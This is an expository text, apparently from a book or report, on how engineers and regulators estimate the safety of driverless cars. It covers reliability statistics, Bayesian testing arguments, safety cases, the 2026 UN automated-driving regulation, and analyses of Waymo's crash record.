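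*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) explains why versions built by separate teams can still fail together. Some inputs are harder than others, and a hard input is likely to make more than one version fail. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two versions independently fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail on one input in a million. Instead, both fail on one in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1), a hundred times as often.

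Extra versions can still make a system safer. Knight and Leveson's experiment found considerable benefits on average, and Littlewood and Rushby knew of no critical failure in the parts of Airbus flight-control systems that used different versions. But the benefit is hard to measure for a particular system. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours but fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would probably contain no joint failures. An engineer who then assumed independence would estimate about 3 system failures in 10 billion hours, when the true rate was about 1 in 10 million hours. To rule out such an error, engineers would have to measure joint failures directly, which brings back the original testing problem.

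### Miles and years for driverless cars

Human drivers crash much more often than airliners suffer catastrophic system failures, so matching them should take less testing. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how much less. They worked at RAND, a policy research organization, and compared fully automated cars with American drivers, who in 2013 had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. Their three questions and answers were:

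| How many miles must the cars drive to... | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| show, without a single failure, that their rate is no higher than the human rate? | 275 million (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| estimate their rate to within 20%, if it is close to the human rate? | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
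| show that their rate is lower than the human rate, if it is really 20% lower? | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

All the answers use 95% confidence. The first row is the 3/*T* bound with miles instead of hours. The second requires about 96 failures, because the relative uncertainty in a count shrinks only with the square root of the count. The third also requires an 80% chance that the test will detect the improvement. It takes the most driving because the two rates are close together, and detecting an improvement of only 5% in the death rate would take 215 billion miles.

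The times in years are for 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, or about 22 million miles a year. With 10,000 cars, the 275 million miles would take less than seven weeks. But a fleet of that size would already be exposing the public to the risk the test is supposed to measure. If the cars were exactly as deadly as human drivers, about three people would die during the test.

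The other assumptions mostly make the task look easier than it is. Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as known and fixed, although many crashes go unreported and the death rate fell by more than a third between 1994 and 2013. Their figures also include motorcycles, which have about 20 times the average death rate. Excluding motorcycles would lower the human rate and increase the required mileage. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't establish safety before cars go on sale, at least for deaths and injuries, and that other methods will have to supplement it.

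### A second channel that may be perfect

One proposal combines testing with the kind of proof described in the previous section. It came out of work on Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler. In such a pair, Littlewood and Rushby call the main system channel A and the backup channel B. They ask how likely A is to fail when needed and how likely B is to contain any dangerous design fault.

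Call these probabilities *p*_A and *p*_B. The plant is in danger only if both channels fail on the same occasion, and B can fail only if it contains a fault. (The argument leaves out hardware breakdowns, which engineers handle separately.) To be cautious, assume that a faulty B fails every time A does. The danger is then no greater than the probability that A fails *and* B is faulty. A fault somewhere in B gives no information about whether A will fail on this particular occasion, so the two probabilities can be multiplied:

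probability of system failure ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B.

This avoids the problem of hard inputs because *p*_B applies to B's whole design rather than its performance on one input. Suppose A handles 30,000 realistic test emergencies without failing, which puts *p*_A below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. If experts are 99% sure that B is perfect, the product is one in a million. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take 3 million emergencies without a failure.

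The reduction in testing comes from the 99%, which is a judgment based on B's simplicity, the proofs of its design and the record of similar work. Judgments about the two channels may also be linked. If A fails a test because its designers misunderstood the requirements, an expert should become less sure of B too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add an allowance *C* for mistakes common to both channels, and suggest 1 in 100,000. The total in this example becomes 1.1 in 100,000, most of it from the allowance. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later returned to these linked judgments in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, and replaced perfection with "quasi-perfection", a failure probability small enough to make little practical difference.

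Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, extend the argument to systems that run continuously. If channel A misses a deadline once in 1,000 hours and experts are 99% sure that channel B never will, the system should miss a deadline at most once in 100,000 hours. Their analysis covers only timing and assumes that the deadlines are right.

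In a car, a run-time monitor like those described earlier could serve as channel B, but its false alarms would matter more than in a reactor, because braking hard for no reason on a highway can cause a crash, while an unnecessary reactor shutdown wastes electricity. Two channels that can each trigger the brakes will miss fewer emergencies but may also raise more false alarms.

### Starting with some confidence

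Before a car reaches public roads, its developers have usually tested its parts, run simulations and perhaps proved some property of its emergency braking. The 3/*T* bound uses none of this evidence. An ordinary Bayesian analysis can include it, but requires a complete prior, which states how likely each possible failure rate is, and nobody has good grounds for choosing one.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires only partial information about the assessor's prior beliefs. In the version in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), the assessor states a confidence *θ* that the car already meets an engineering goal *ε*, such as a death rate a hundred times lower than the human one. The assessor also states the lowest rate that is physically plausible. Many priors fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least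 favorable conclusion.

If the test produces no deaths, the least favorable prior has only two possibilities. Either the car only just meets its goal, with probability *θ*, or its rate is just above *p*, the highest rate the assessor would accept. To be able to say with probability *C* that the rate is below *p*, the car must drive

*n* = ln[*C*(1 − *θ*) / ((1 − *C*)*θ*)] / (*p* − *ε*) miles.

Setting *p* to Kalra and Paddock's human death rate and *C* to 95% gives these distances:

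| Confidence before road testing that the car meets its goal | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

Starting with 90% confidence before testing reduces Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles by about three-quarters, while an assessor who starts with little confidence needs more miles than they calculated. An assessor who starts at 95% has assumed the conclusion. This approach also assumes that the starting confidence, *θ*, is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing *θ* on how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, later turned out to be free of safety faults, but the first driverless cars had few predecessors to count.

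A single death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, assuming 90% initial confidence and a lowest plausible rate of one death in 10¹⁵ miles, an example from Zhao and colleagues. The requirement rises because the least favorable prior now makes the safe possibility a nearly perfect car. A death in such a car would be extremely unlikely, so it is strong evidence for the unsafe possibility. The standard calculation for one death requires only 435 million miles. An assessor can't use the method to reduce the required miles after a clean test and then switch to the standard calculation after a death.

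The records also need enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can mistakenly intervene when it isn't needed or fail to intervene when it is. A log of 50,000 decisions might contain four mistakes without recording which kind each was. Salako and Muhammad found that conclusions drawn from such data can be dangerously optimistic, even when assessors try to use it cautiously.

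Salako and Muhammad also describe confidence bootstrapping, a way to use this kind of inference after release. A company first runs its cars under conditions that limit the total risk, and expands only as safe operation strengthens its predictions for the next period. This makes the required mileage easier to reach, but some of the evidence comes from exposing the public to a system that nobody has yet shown to be safe enough.

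### Crashes and near misses instead of deaths

The crash column in Kalra and Paddock's table has much smaller numbers because crashes are about 170 times as common as deaths. To use crashes as evidence about deaths, engineers have to assume that an automated car's crashes are about as deadly as a human driver's. That assumption may be wrong, because a car could avoid most parking-lot scrapes and still fail to detect a truck across a highway. By 2015, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles and had been in 11 crashes. Researchers who compared them with human drivers found signs of fewer minor crashes, but could draw no conclusion about injuries or deaths.

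Another way to get more data is to count a dangerous behavior instead of the harm it causes. For example, automatic emergency braking sometimes brakes for no reason. Suppose another car is close behind in one case out of ten, its driver can't stop in half of those cases, and one in five of the resulting crashes is serious. Then 1 in 100 false brakings causes serious harm (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2), so the acceptable rate of false braking is 100 times the acceptable rate of harm, and the test can be 100 times shorter. The three fractions have to be right for the system under test. Fractions from an older model may be wrong if the new one tends to brake in heavier traffic.

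Near misses provide even more information. In extreme value analysis, engineers record how close the car came to a collision in each encounter, fit a curve to the closest cases and extend it to the point of contact. Betschinske and colleagues cite studies in which the resulting estimates matched known crash statistics and needed much less driving than the standard test, though the results depended strongly on how the researchers measured closeness. The method assumes that collisions are more extreme versions of near misses. That is reasonable for a car that sometimes brakes a little late, but a car that fails to detect a pedestrian at all may crash without a series of increasingly close near misses beforehand.

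Companies have counted takeovers by test drivers for years. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted reliability-growth models to 51 months of these records from Waymo, a driverless-car company. In their 2020 study, Zhao and colleagues described forecasts from such models as useful for planning but unsuitable as a basis for safety decisions. Drivers may take over when no crash was coming, and a falling trend in takeovers can't show how often the remaining rare failures will happen.

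### Simulated miles

Developers can simulate far more miles than they can drive. By 2020, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven about 20 million on public roads. Importance sampling makes simulated miles more useful by focusing on dangerous situations. If a car cuts in sharply once every 10,000 miles in real traffic, engineers might simulate it once every 10 miles and count each resulting crash as a thousandth of a crash. This weighting lets them estimate the crash rate in ordinary driving with far less computing.

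The correction is accurate only if cut-ins really happen once in 10,000 miles. If they happen once in 1,000, the estimated number of crashes from cut-ins will be too low by a factor of ten. The simulator also has to reproduce sensors, tires and other drivers accurately enough, and the list of situations must include the ones that cause real crashes. Betschinske and colleagues found no agreed standard for how complete such a list has to be.

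Engineers can avoid some of these problems by replaying recordings from real drives through new software. This works best when only the software has changed, because a camera with a different resolution or mounting position would have recorded different images. A replay also can't show how other drivers would have reacted if the new software had taken a different path.

Betschinske and colleagues, funded by the car-parts supplier Continental, assessed ten ways to reduce road testing, including most of those above. They found that none was both widely accepted and fully worked out, and none could completely replace road tests. Some methods saved less testing than they appeared to. For example, sequential testing, in which engineers check results continuously and stop once the evidence is strong enough, is useful when failures occur. But for it to be shorter than the shortest failure-free test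 at 99% confidence, engineers would have to accept a chance of about 92% or more that a system good enough to pass would fail the test.

### Updates and unfamiliar conditions

These calculations apply to the system that engineers tested, but driving software changes often. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that test evidence for a reliability claim must come from the same version of the software. If Kalra and Paddock's 100 cars received an update every month, each version would drive about 1.8 million miles. If nobody died, the upper bound on that version's death rate would be 164 per 100 million miles, about 150 times the human rate.

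Discarding all earlier miles after each small update may be too strict. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the overall failure rate could stay roughly constant if a simple, unchanged safety system catches most of the main software's errors. Salako and Muhammad mention later methods that carry earlier evidence forward when there is reason to believe an update made the car safer. That reason must come from something other than the old mileage, and even small changes to software can greatly change its behavior.

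Test conditions can also differ from those of ordinary use. Developers usually put a trained driver behind the wheel, ready to prevent a crash. When the driver takes over, engineers have to simulate what the car would have done. Traffic changes over the years, and a car tested in one city may meet different roads and driving habits in another.

Even a perfectly representative test gives an average over all conditions, and can show little about any one of them. Suppose the cars drive 275 million miles without a death, and 1% of those miles are in fog. With only 2.75 million miles in fog, their death rate there could still be 100 times the average human rate. If the cars never encountered a flooded road, the test puts no upper limit on their death rate there, even though floods are foreseeable.

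## Safety cases and approval for conditions that cannot all be listed

If a developer's test cars never encountered a flooded road, the developer can flood a test track. But the tests may also have missed a mudslide, a loose horse or a mattress falling off a truck in fog. Each new test covers one more foreseeable condition, but nobody can tell when the list is complete. Regulators have therefore turned to safety cases for automated vehicles, in which the developer has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable even though some conditions are missing from the list.

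### Why the list is never complete

The engineers of Paris Metro Line 14 could list nearly everything that might happen on their track. A public road is what engineers call an open context, where new situations keep arising. Nolte, Salem and colleagues argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) that developers can't foresee every situation a system will meet in its lifetime, so they can reduce its residual risk but never remove it. Machine learning adds other difficulties, but even a car that ran entirely on hand-written rules would meet situations its programmers had not imagined.

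Even familiar conditions combine in too many ways to test them all. Suppose 20 factors describe a traffic scene, such as the weather, the light and the position of the nearest cyclist, and each can take five values. That makes 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, different scenes. A simulator running a thousand scenes per second would take about 3,000 years. Engineers can instead choose scenes so that every *pair* of values from different factors occurs at least once, which takes fewer than a hundred scenes. This covers hazards that depend on two factors, such as low sun and a wet road. It may miss a hazard that depends on four, because there are about 3 million combinations of four values. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) mentions obstacles that are dangerous only when other obstacles stand in particular places.

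Rare events are a separate problem. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that finding and fixing surprises may not make a car safe if there are enough different kinds of surprise. Suppose a car meets a dangerous surprise once every 100,000 miles, or about 100 times in 10 million miles. If there are ten kinds of surprise, each occurring once in a million miles, engineers will have seen each kind about ten times and can fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 10 billion miles, nearly all of the 100 surprises will be different, and fixing all 100 removes 0.1% of the danger.

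The developer's log helps to distinguish these two situations. Under a statistical rule called Good–Turing estimation, the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is roughly the share of past surprises whose kind has occurred exactly once. That share is close to zero if there are ten kinds and close to one if there are 100,000. The rule estimates how often new kinds of surprise will occur, but not how much harm they will do.

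The list of conditions also goes out of date. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes *covariate shift*, in which the mix of inputs, *p*(*x*), changes while the right answer to each input, *p*(*y*|*x*), stays the same. This happens when developers train a vision system on daytime pictures and then use it at night, when a stop sign looks different but still means stop. A camera mount that works loose over the years, or thicker fog than the designers expected, can have the same effect.

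### How ISO 21448 sorts scenarios

The ISO 21448 standard divides driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether the system handles them safely:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: engineers check that it stays safe | Area 2: engineers change the system or its domain, then test the change |
| Unknown | Area 4: harmless, but nobody knows it | Area 3: engineers search for these scenarios, which moves them to area 2 |

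For area 2, engineers start with *triggering conditions*, the specific circumstances that expose a weakness. A low sun behind a pedestrian in pale clothing might be one. They then reduce the risk until reducing it further would cost far more than it was worth, and verify that the system handles the known hazards. They cannot do this for area 3 because they don't know what to fix, so they explore with randomized simulations and other tests that are not limited to scenarios they already had in mind.

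Searching for new scenarios is getting easier. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander built a tool that runs on a laptop, in which one language model proposes scenarios, a second criticizes them and a simulator tests them. It found more edge cases and hazards than the methods they compared it with. But finding more scenarios doesn't show how many remain in area 3. ISO 21448 therefore requires evidence that the residual risk is below an acceptable level, not that area 3 is empty. Providing that evidence again requires the statistical tests described in the previous section, which take billions of miles of driving.

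### A safety case for a shuttle bus

Suppose a company wants to run a small shuttle around a hospital campus with nobody monitoring it. The shuttle follows a fixed loop at up to 5 meters per second (11 mph), in daylight and without snow. A full safety case might fill hundreds of pages, but one branch of it could look like this:

| Part | Content | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The shuttle will not hit a pedestrian who steps into its path | It leaves out passengers who fall when the shuttle brakes |
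| Argument | The shuttle detects anyone within 20 meters and can stop in 7.5 | The software may detect a person but misjudge where they are going |
| Evidence | 3,000 staged crossings without a missed detection, plus brake tests | The volunteers were healthy adults, and hospital visitors may use wheelchairs or crutches |
| Assumption | Nobody first comes into view closer than 7.5 meters ahead | Something may block the shuttle's view |
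| Rebuttal | Delivery vans park beside the clinic entrance | It helps only if somebody thinks of it |

At 5 m/s, the shuttle needs 5 × 0.5 + 5²/(2 × 2.5) = 7.5 meters to stop, assuming it takes half a second to respond and brakes gently, at 2.5 m/s², to protect frail passengers. If someone steps out from behind a van 4 meters ahead, the shuttle travels 2.5 meters before it starts to brake and hits the person at about 4.2 m/s (9 mph). The company could answer the rebuttal by slowing the shuttle to 3 m/s beside parked vehicles, so that it stops in 3.3 meters. It could also ask the hospital to ban parking there, but the shuttle's safety would then depend on how well the hospital enforces the ban.

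By the 3/*T* bound, 3,000 crossings without a miss show only that the shuttle misses at most one person in 1,000. If ten people a day step in front of it, that allows three or four misses a year. A second sensor with its own 3,000 tests without a miss would reduce that to one miss in about 270 years, provided that the two sensors fail independently. But heavy rain could blind both, so the company has to study the sensors in rain or exclude heavy rain from the operational design domain. If it excludes heavy rain, it must show what the shuttle does when a storm begins halfway around the loop.

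UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires developers to write a safety case and go through long lists of hazards, design faults and common mistakes in reasoning. For many items, they must either deal with the problem or justify leaving it out. The standard doesn't set a pass mark or a required number of test miles. Underwriters Laboratories first published it in 2020, and Koopman led the writing. The lists help developers find problems they might have missed by drawing on other people's experience, but they can't include hazards or rebuttals that nobody has thought of.

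UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when a claim in the safety case is no longer true. For the shuttle, one indicator might be how often a person first comes into view within 7.5 meters. If the safety case assumes this never happens but the log shows it happening twice a week, the company learns that its argument is wrong, possibly before the shuttle has hurt anyone.

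### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A performance indicator may take weeks to reveal a problem. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to flag unfamiliar conditions as they arise. A program compares each new input with the system's training data or checks how uncertain the system is about that input. If the input seems too unfamiliar, the vehicle can slow down, stop or request help.

Hodge, Paterson and Habli use traffic signs to separate three kinds of gap:

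- A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain of a car built for Europe.
- A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training pictures contain too few examples of it.
- Another sign is well represented in the pictures, but the network failed to learn it.

A car that only checks whether it has left its domain, for example by consulting a map, will not detect the rare sign. A detector that looks for inputs unlike the training data may flag that sign, but it has no basis for flagging a dangerous scene that resembles the training data, such as the sign that the network failed to learn.

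The comparison can go wrong. Nalisnick and colleagues showed in 2019 that image models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles could rate pictures of house numbers as more typical than their training photographs. Hodge and colleagues note that some training data is too dangerous or expensive to collect, and the same is true of some data for testing a detector. Their review treats detection as one piece of evidence in a safety case that needs a plan for what happens after an alarm.

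False alarms limit how sensitive a detector can be. If the shuttle checks its surroundings once a second for ten hours, it makes 36,000 checks a day. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would stop it 36 times. To get down to one false stop a day, the company would have to make the detector less sensitive, so that it raises only one false alarm in 36,000 checks, but it will then miss more truly strange inputs.

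### The UN regulation on automated driving

International rules for automated vehicles now center on the safety case. On June 24, 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for systems that do all the driving, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the European Union and Japan, where an authority approves vehicles before sale. A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is a template that the United States, China and others may write into their own law. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both apply from SAE Level 3 upward, so they don't cover cars whose drivers must watch the road.

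Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that it was expected to take effect in about a month, but a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives countries six months to object. The regulation takes effect if no more than a fifth of them do.

Both texts require the manufacturer to argue, with evidence, that its system is free from unreasonable risk, and an authority or assessor reviews the argument. Neither requires proof that a vehicle is safe in all foreseeable conditions. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* points out that the texts set no numerical limit on crashes or deaths. A co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on tests with pass marks, according to meeting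 records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

The car industry usually defines safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk". *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) notes that a manufacturer must be able to defend its claim to meet this definition before release, after release and in any liability case. Which risks count as unreasonable depends on what society will tolerate, so engineers can't settle the question by measurement alone.

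The rules also require the system to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". This standard is higher than that of an average driver, but nobody has yet settled how to measure it. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply the concept. They can use either data on real drivers or a model of how a careful driver would behave, and the guidance favors neither method. The forum is due to vote on the guidance in March 2027.

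The January 2026 draft also required that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions". The UN's earlier rule for automated lane keeping, as Lexploria reproduces it, prohibited only collisions that were "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, objected that no system could meet the draft's absolute requirement, because sensors can be blocked, road users are unpredictable and there are physical limits on braking.

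The rules still require authorities to check whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. The Alliance complains that the draft did not specify how many scenarios are enough or how to measure foreseeability, which leaves "an infinite test space". The complaint is fair, because approval depends on whether an assessor finds the list of scenarios convincing rather than on whether it is complete.

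Three other requirements support the safety case. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, which sets out procedures and responsibilities for the vehicle's whole life. They must test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that their simulators are credible. They must also monitor vehicles in service, report serious events and correct the safety case when it proves wrong. Nolte and colleagues consider such monitoring unavoidable in an open context, and say a company should be ready to ground its fleet in severe cases.

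Monitoring in service is still being developed. According to an April proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a vehicle that can't continue must stop itself, but it need not generate a report if it stops in an unsafe place. The European Commission has been studying indicators that might give warning before crashes happen. A Commission paper summarized by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that the gap to the vehicle ahead was one of the better indicators in records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, it would pick out the crash about 88% of the time. The Commission has also proposed emergency plans for fleet-wide failures, since a software fault can be present in every car at once.

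### What the fallback user has to do

The rules distinguish features that need a *fallback user*, who must be ready to take over on request like a Level 3 driver, from features that don't. The January draft requires the car to assess continuously whether the fallback user is awake and correctly seated. Billings wanted automation to monitor people in this way, but under the draft the fallback user no longer has to monitor the automation.

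In October, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed amendments on the handover from the car to a person (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Warnings would have to grow stronger if the person did not respond. The car would switch off any films or games allowed during automated driving. If there was too little time for a safe takeover, or the person still wasn't engaged when the time ran out, the car would have to stop by itself.

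### Fewer deaths overall, or no unreasonable risk anywhere

A system can reduce deaths overall and still create an unreasonable risk in one situation. Imagine a city in which human drivers kill 100 people a year, and in which automated cars would do the same amount of driving with these results:

| People killed in a year | Human drivers | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| In vehicles | 85 | 40 |
| On foot | 15 | 30 |
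| Total | 100 | 70 |

The automated cars are a clear improvement when judged by total casualties. But they kill twice as many pedestrians, perhaps because they fail to recognize people in dark clothing at night. They therefore fail a standard that allows no unreasonable risk in any particular situation.

Koopman, partly in work with the legal scholar William Widen, argues that a better average safety record is not enough. A good average can hide a transfer of risk to people who never chose to ride in the cars. Judging cars by their average would also excuse behavior that nobody would excuse in a person, such as speeding past a stopped school bus after years of careful driving. And the average takes hundreds of millions of miles to establish, while a specific dangerous behavior may show up in the first week.

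US law already works partly this way. The Motor Vehicle Safety Act defines safety in terms of unreasonable risk (Consumer Reports, 2026), and regulators mostly apply the idea when they investigate defects. The public seems to want automated vehicles to be safer than human-driven cars, not just equally safe. In a December 2024 Consumer Reports survey, 68% of US adults wanted stricter vehicle safety standards for automated vehicles than for ordinary ones, and 3% wanted looser ones. When theScottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales consulted on three possible standards, including "safer than the average human driver", some respondents considered all three too low.

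The main reply is that waiting for perfection leads to more deaths, because human drivers keep crashing in the meantime. In the imaginary city, each year of delay means 30 more deaths overall. This is a strong argument against requiring perfection, but Koopman's standard of "no unreasonable risk" allows some residual risk. The two sides still disagree about what to do when developers know about a hazard and need time to fix it. If repairing the cars' night vision takes a year, someone who counts total deaths would release them now, while someone who thinks pedestrians should not be endangered to make passengers safer would wait.

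Often the developer can avoid the choice by narrowing the operational design domain. The cars could start on highways, where few people walk, or drive only in daylight. This would save fewer of the 45 lives in vehicles, but it would avoid the extra pedestrian deaths at night. However, the developer can exclude only the conditions it knows are dangerous, so unknown hazards will remain.

### Who checks the argument

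The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, and they already believe it is safe. Confirmation bias may therefore lead them to look harder for evidence that it is safe than for evidence that it isn't. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has criticized safety cases for this reason and wants analysts to look for ways a system could be unsafe.

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The safety case was only about a year old. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that it had missed the key dangers. The people who compiled it had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had been flying for 30 years. The review also criticized the company that acted as independent adviser, so outside review does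 not guarantee that a safety case is sound.

Consumer Reports fears that safety cases for automated cars could become "unreviewed self-attestations", particularly in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. It wants an agency or independent experts to check the claims. It also wants companies to report how many miles their systems drive, because crash counts mean little without mileage. The Alliance accepts that an independent view can help but wants to allow internal reviewers, provided they are organizationally separate from the developers. It also doubts that any government has the expertise to assess a safety case in the depth proposed in the UN draft.

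Driving software may make the assessor's job even harder. Engineers traditionally divide a safety case by component, with one set of requirements for detecting pedestrians and another for staying in the lane. Some newer cars use a single neural network that turns camera images directly into driving decisions, which leaves fewer components to examine separately. In October, Japan asked the UN group to consider whether such systems need separate rules, saying that their behavior is hard to reproduce and that the cause of an accident is hard to find.

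A reviewer needs to see the developer's doubts, but the law may discourage the developer from recording them. An honest safety case for the hospital shuttle would mention the vans, the rain and the missing wheelchair tests. If the shuttle hit someone, the victim's lawyers could use those pages as evidence that the company knew about these problems. The Alliance has asked for protection against such use of internal safety analyses in court. That protection would remove a reason for companies to write fewer rebuttals, but it might also deprive an injured pedestrian of the clearest evidence of what the company knew.

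## The crash record of driverless cars

A safety case predicts how a system will behave, and once cars are running without drivers, their crash record can test the prediction. The largest published record is Waymo's. By the end of June 2026, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

Waymo compares these taxis with average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. Its published differences imply roughly these numbers of crashes:

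| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |

The counts include crashes that other drivers caused and injuries to anyone involved, such as pedestrians and people in other cars. Among injury crashes with other vehicles, the percentage reduction is largest at intersections, where Waymo's cars were in 15 crashes instead of the expected 404 (96% fewer). It is smallest in front-to-rear collisions, with 88 instead of 169 (48% fewer).

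### How the human benchmark works

The "expected" column depends on several choices. Waymo starts with police crash records and traffic counts from the counties where it operates, and uses only the data for passenger vehicles on surface streets. It leaves out freeways because it has driven too few miles on them for a comparison.

Next, it counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other. That is one crash per 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Waymo's record includes every crash that one of its cars is in, so the second figure is the fair comparison. Using the first would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

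Two corrections then raise the human rate. Taxis spend more time than other cars in dense districts, where crashes are more common, so Waymo weights the human rate by where its own cars drive. According to Waymo's release notes (2025), this raised the rate by 18% to 29% in data up to July 2024, depending on the type of crash. The second correction applies only to the any-injury rate. Federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo adds these to the human figure.

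Both corrections favor Waymo, but its injury crash rate is well below the human rate even without them. The corrected human rate is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's is 0.67. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the human rate falls to about 2.6. If the location weighting still adds 29%, removing that as well lowers the human rate to about 2.0, and Waymo's rate would still be about 66% lower.

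The benchmark also doesn't account for time of day, and doing so would probably favor Waymo further. Its taxis do about four times as large a share of their driving overnight as human drivers do, and human crash rates rise sharply after midnight. Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*, describes a company study that compared Waymo's cars with the human crash rate for the same hours, days and places. Over 127 million miles, the cars were in 359 fewer injury crashes than expected, including 189 fewer between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

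### Insurers' studies

Waymo's researchers have published their methods in peer-reviewed journals, but they are assessing their employer's product. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, made its own comparison using Waymo's mileage and the crash reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator.

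These reports include many bumps that no ordinary driver would report. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, rather than estimating how many similar bumps human drivers have. They ignored damage to expensive sensors. Although they counted doubtful cases as reportable, they judged 78% of the 736 crashes in their sample too minor to report.

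Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, this left 64 Waymo crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. The human rate was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower. Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure, even though Teoh and colleagues did not adjust for injuries that human drivers fail to report.

The results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. The San Francisco figure may understate the difference, because California's police records miss many crashes that only damage property. Waymo's injury crash rate in the city was 76% lower than the human rate. In Austin, Waymo's overall rate was 3% higher, but that result is based on two crashes.

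Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police records. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo that covered 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the overall driving population. It had 86% and 90% fewer than people driving the newest cars, which have better safety equipment, so Waymo's newer vehicles explain little of the difference.

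### Disputes about the comparison

About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside. An empty car has no passengers to injure, which lowers its injury rate even if it drives no more safely. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured this effect in federal reports from several companies. Among the more severe crashes, someone was hurt in 14% of those involving an empty driverless car, 44% involving an occupied one and 66% involving a human-driven car. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap in severity between driverless and human-driven cars.

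Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes are down by 82% too. The IIHS figure of 68% also includes crashes without injuries, so empty cars can't explain it. But someone deciding whether to ride in a Waymo should discount the injury figures somewhat, because the car won't be empty.

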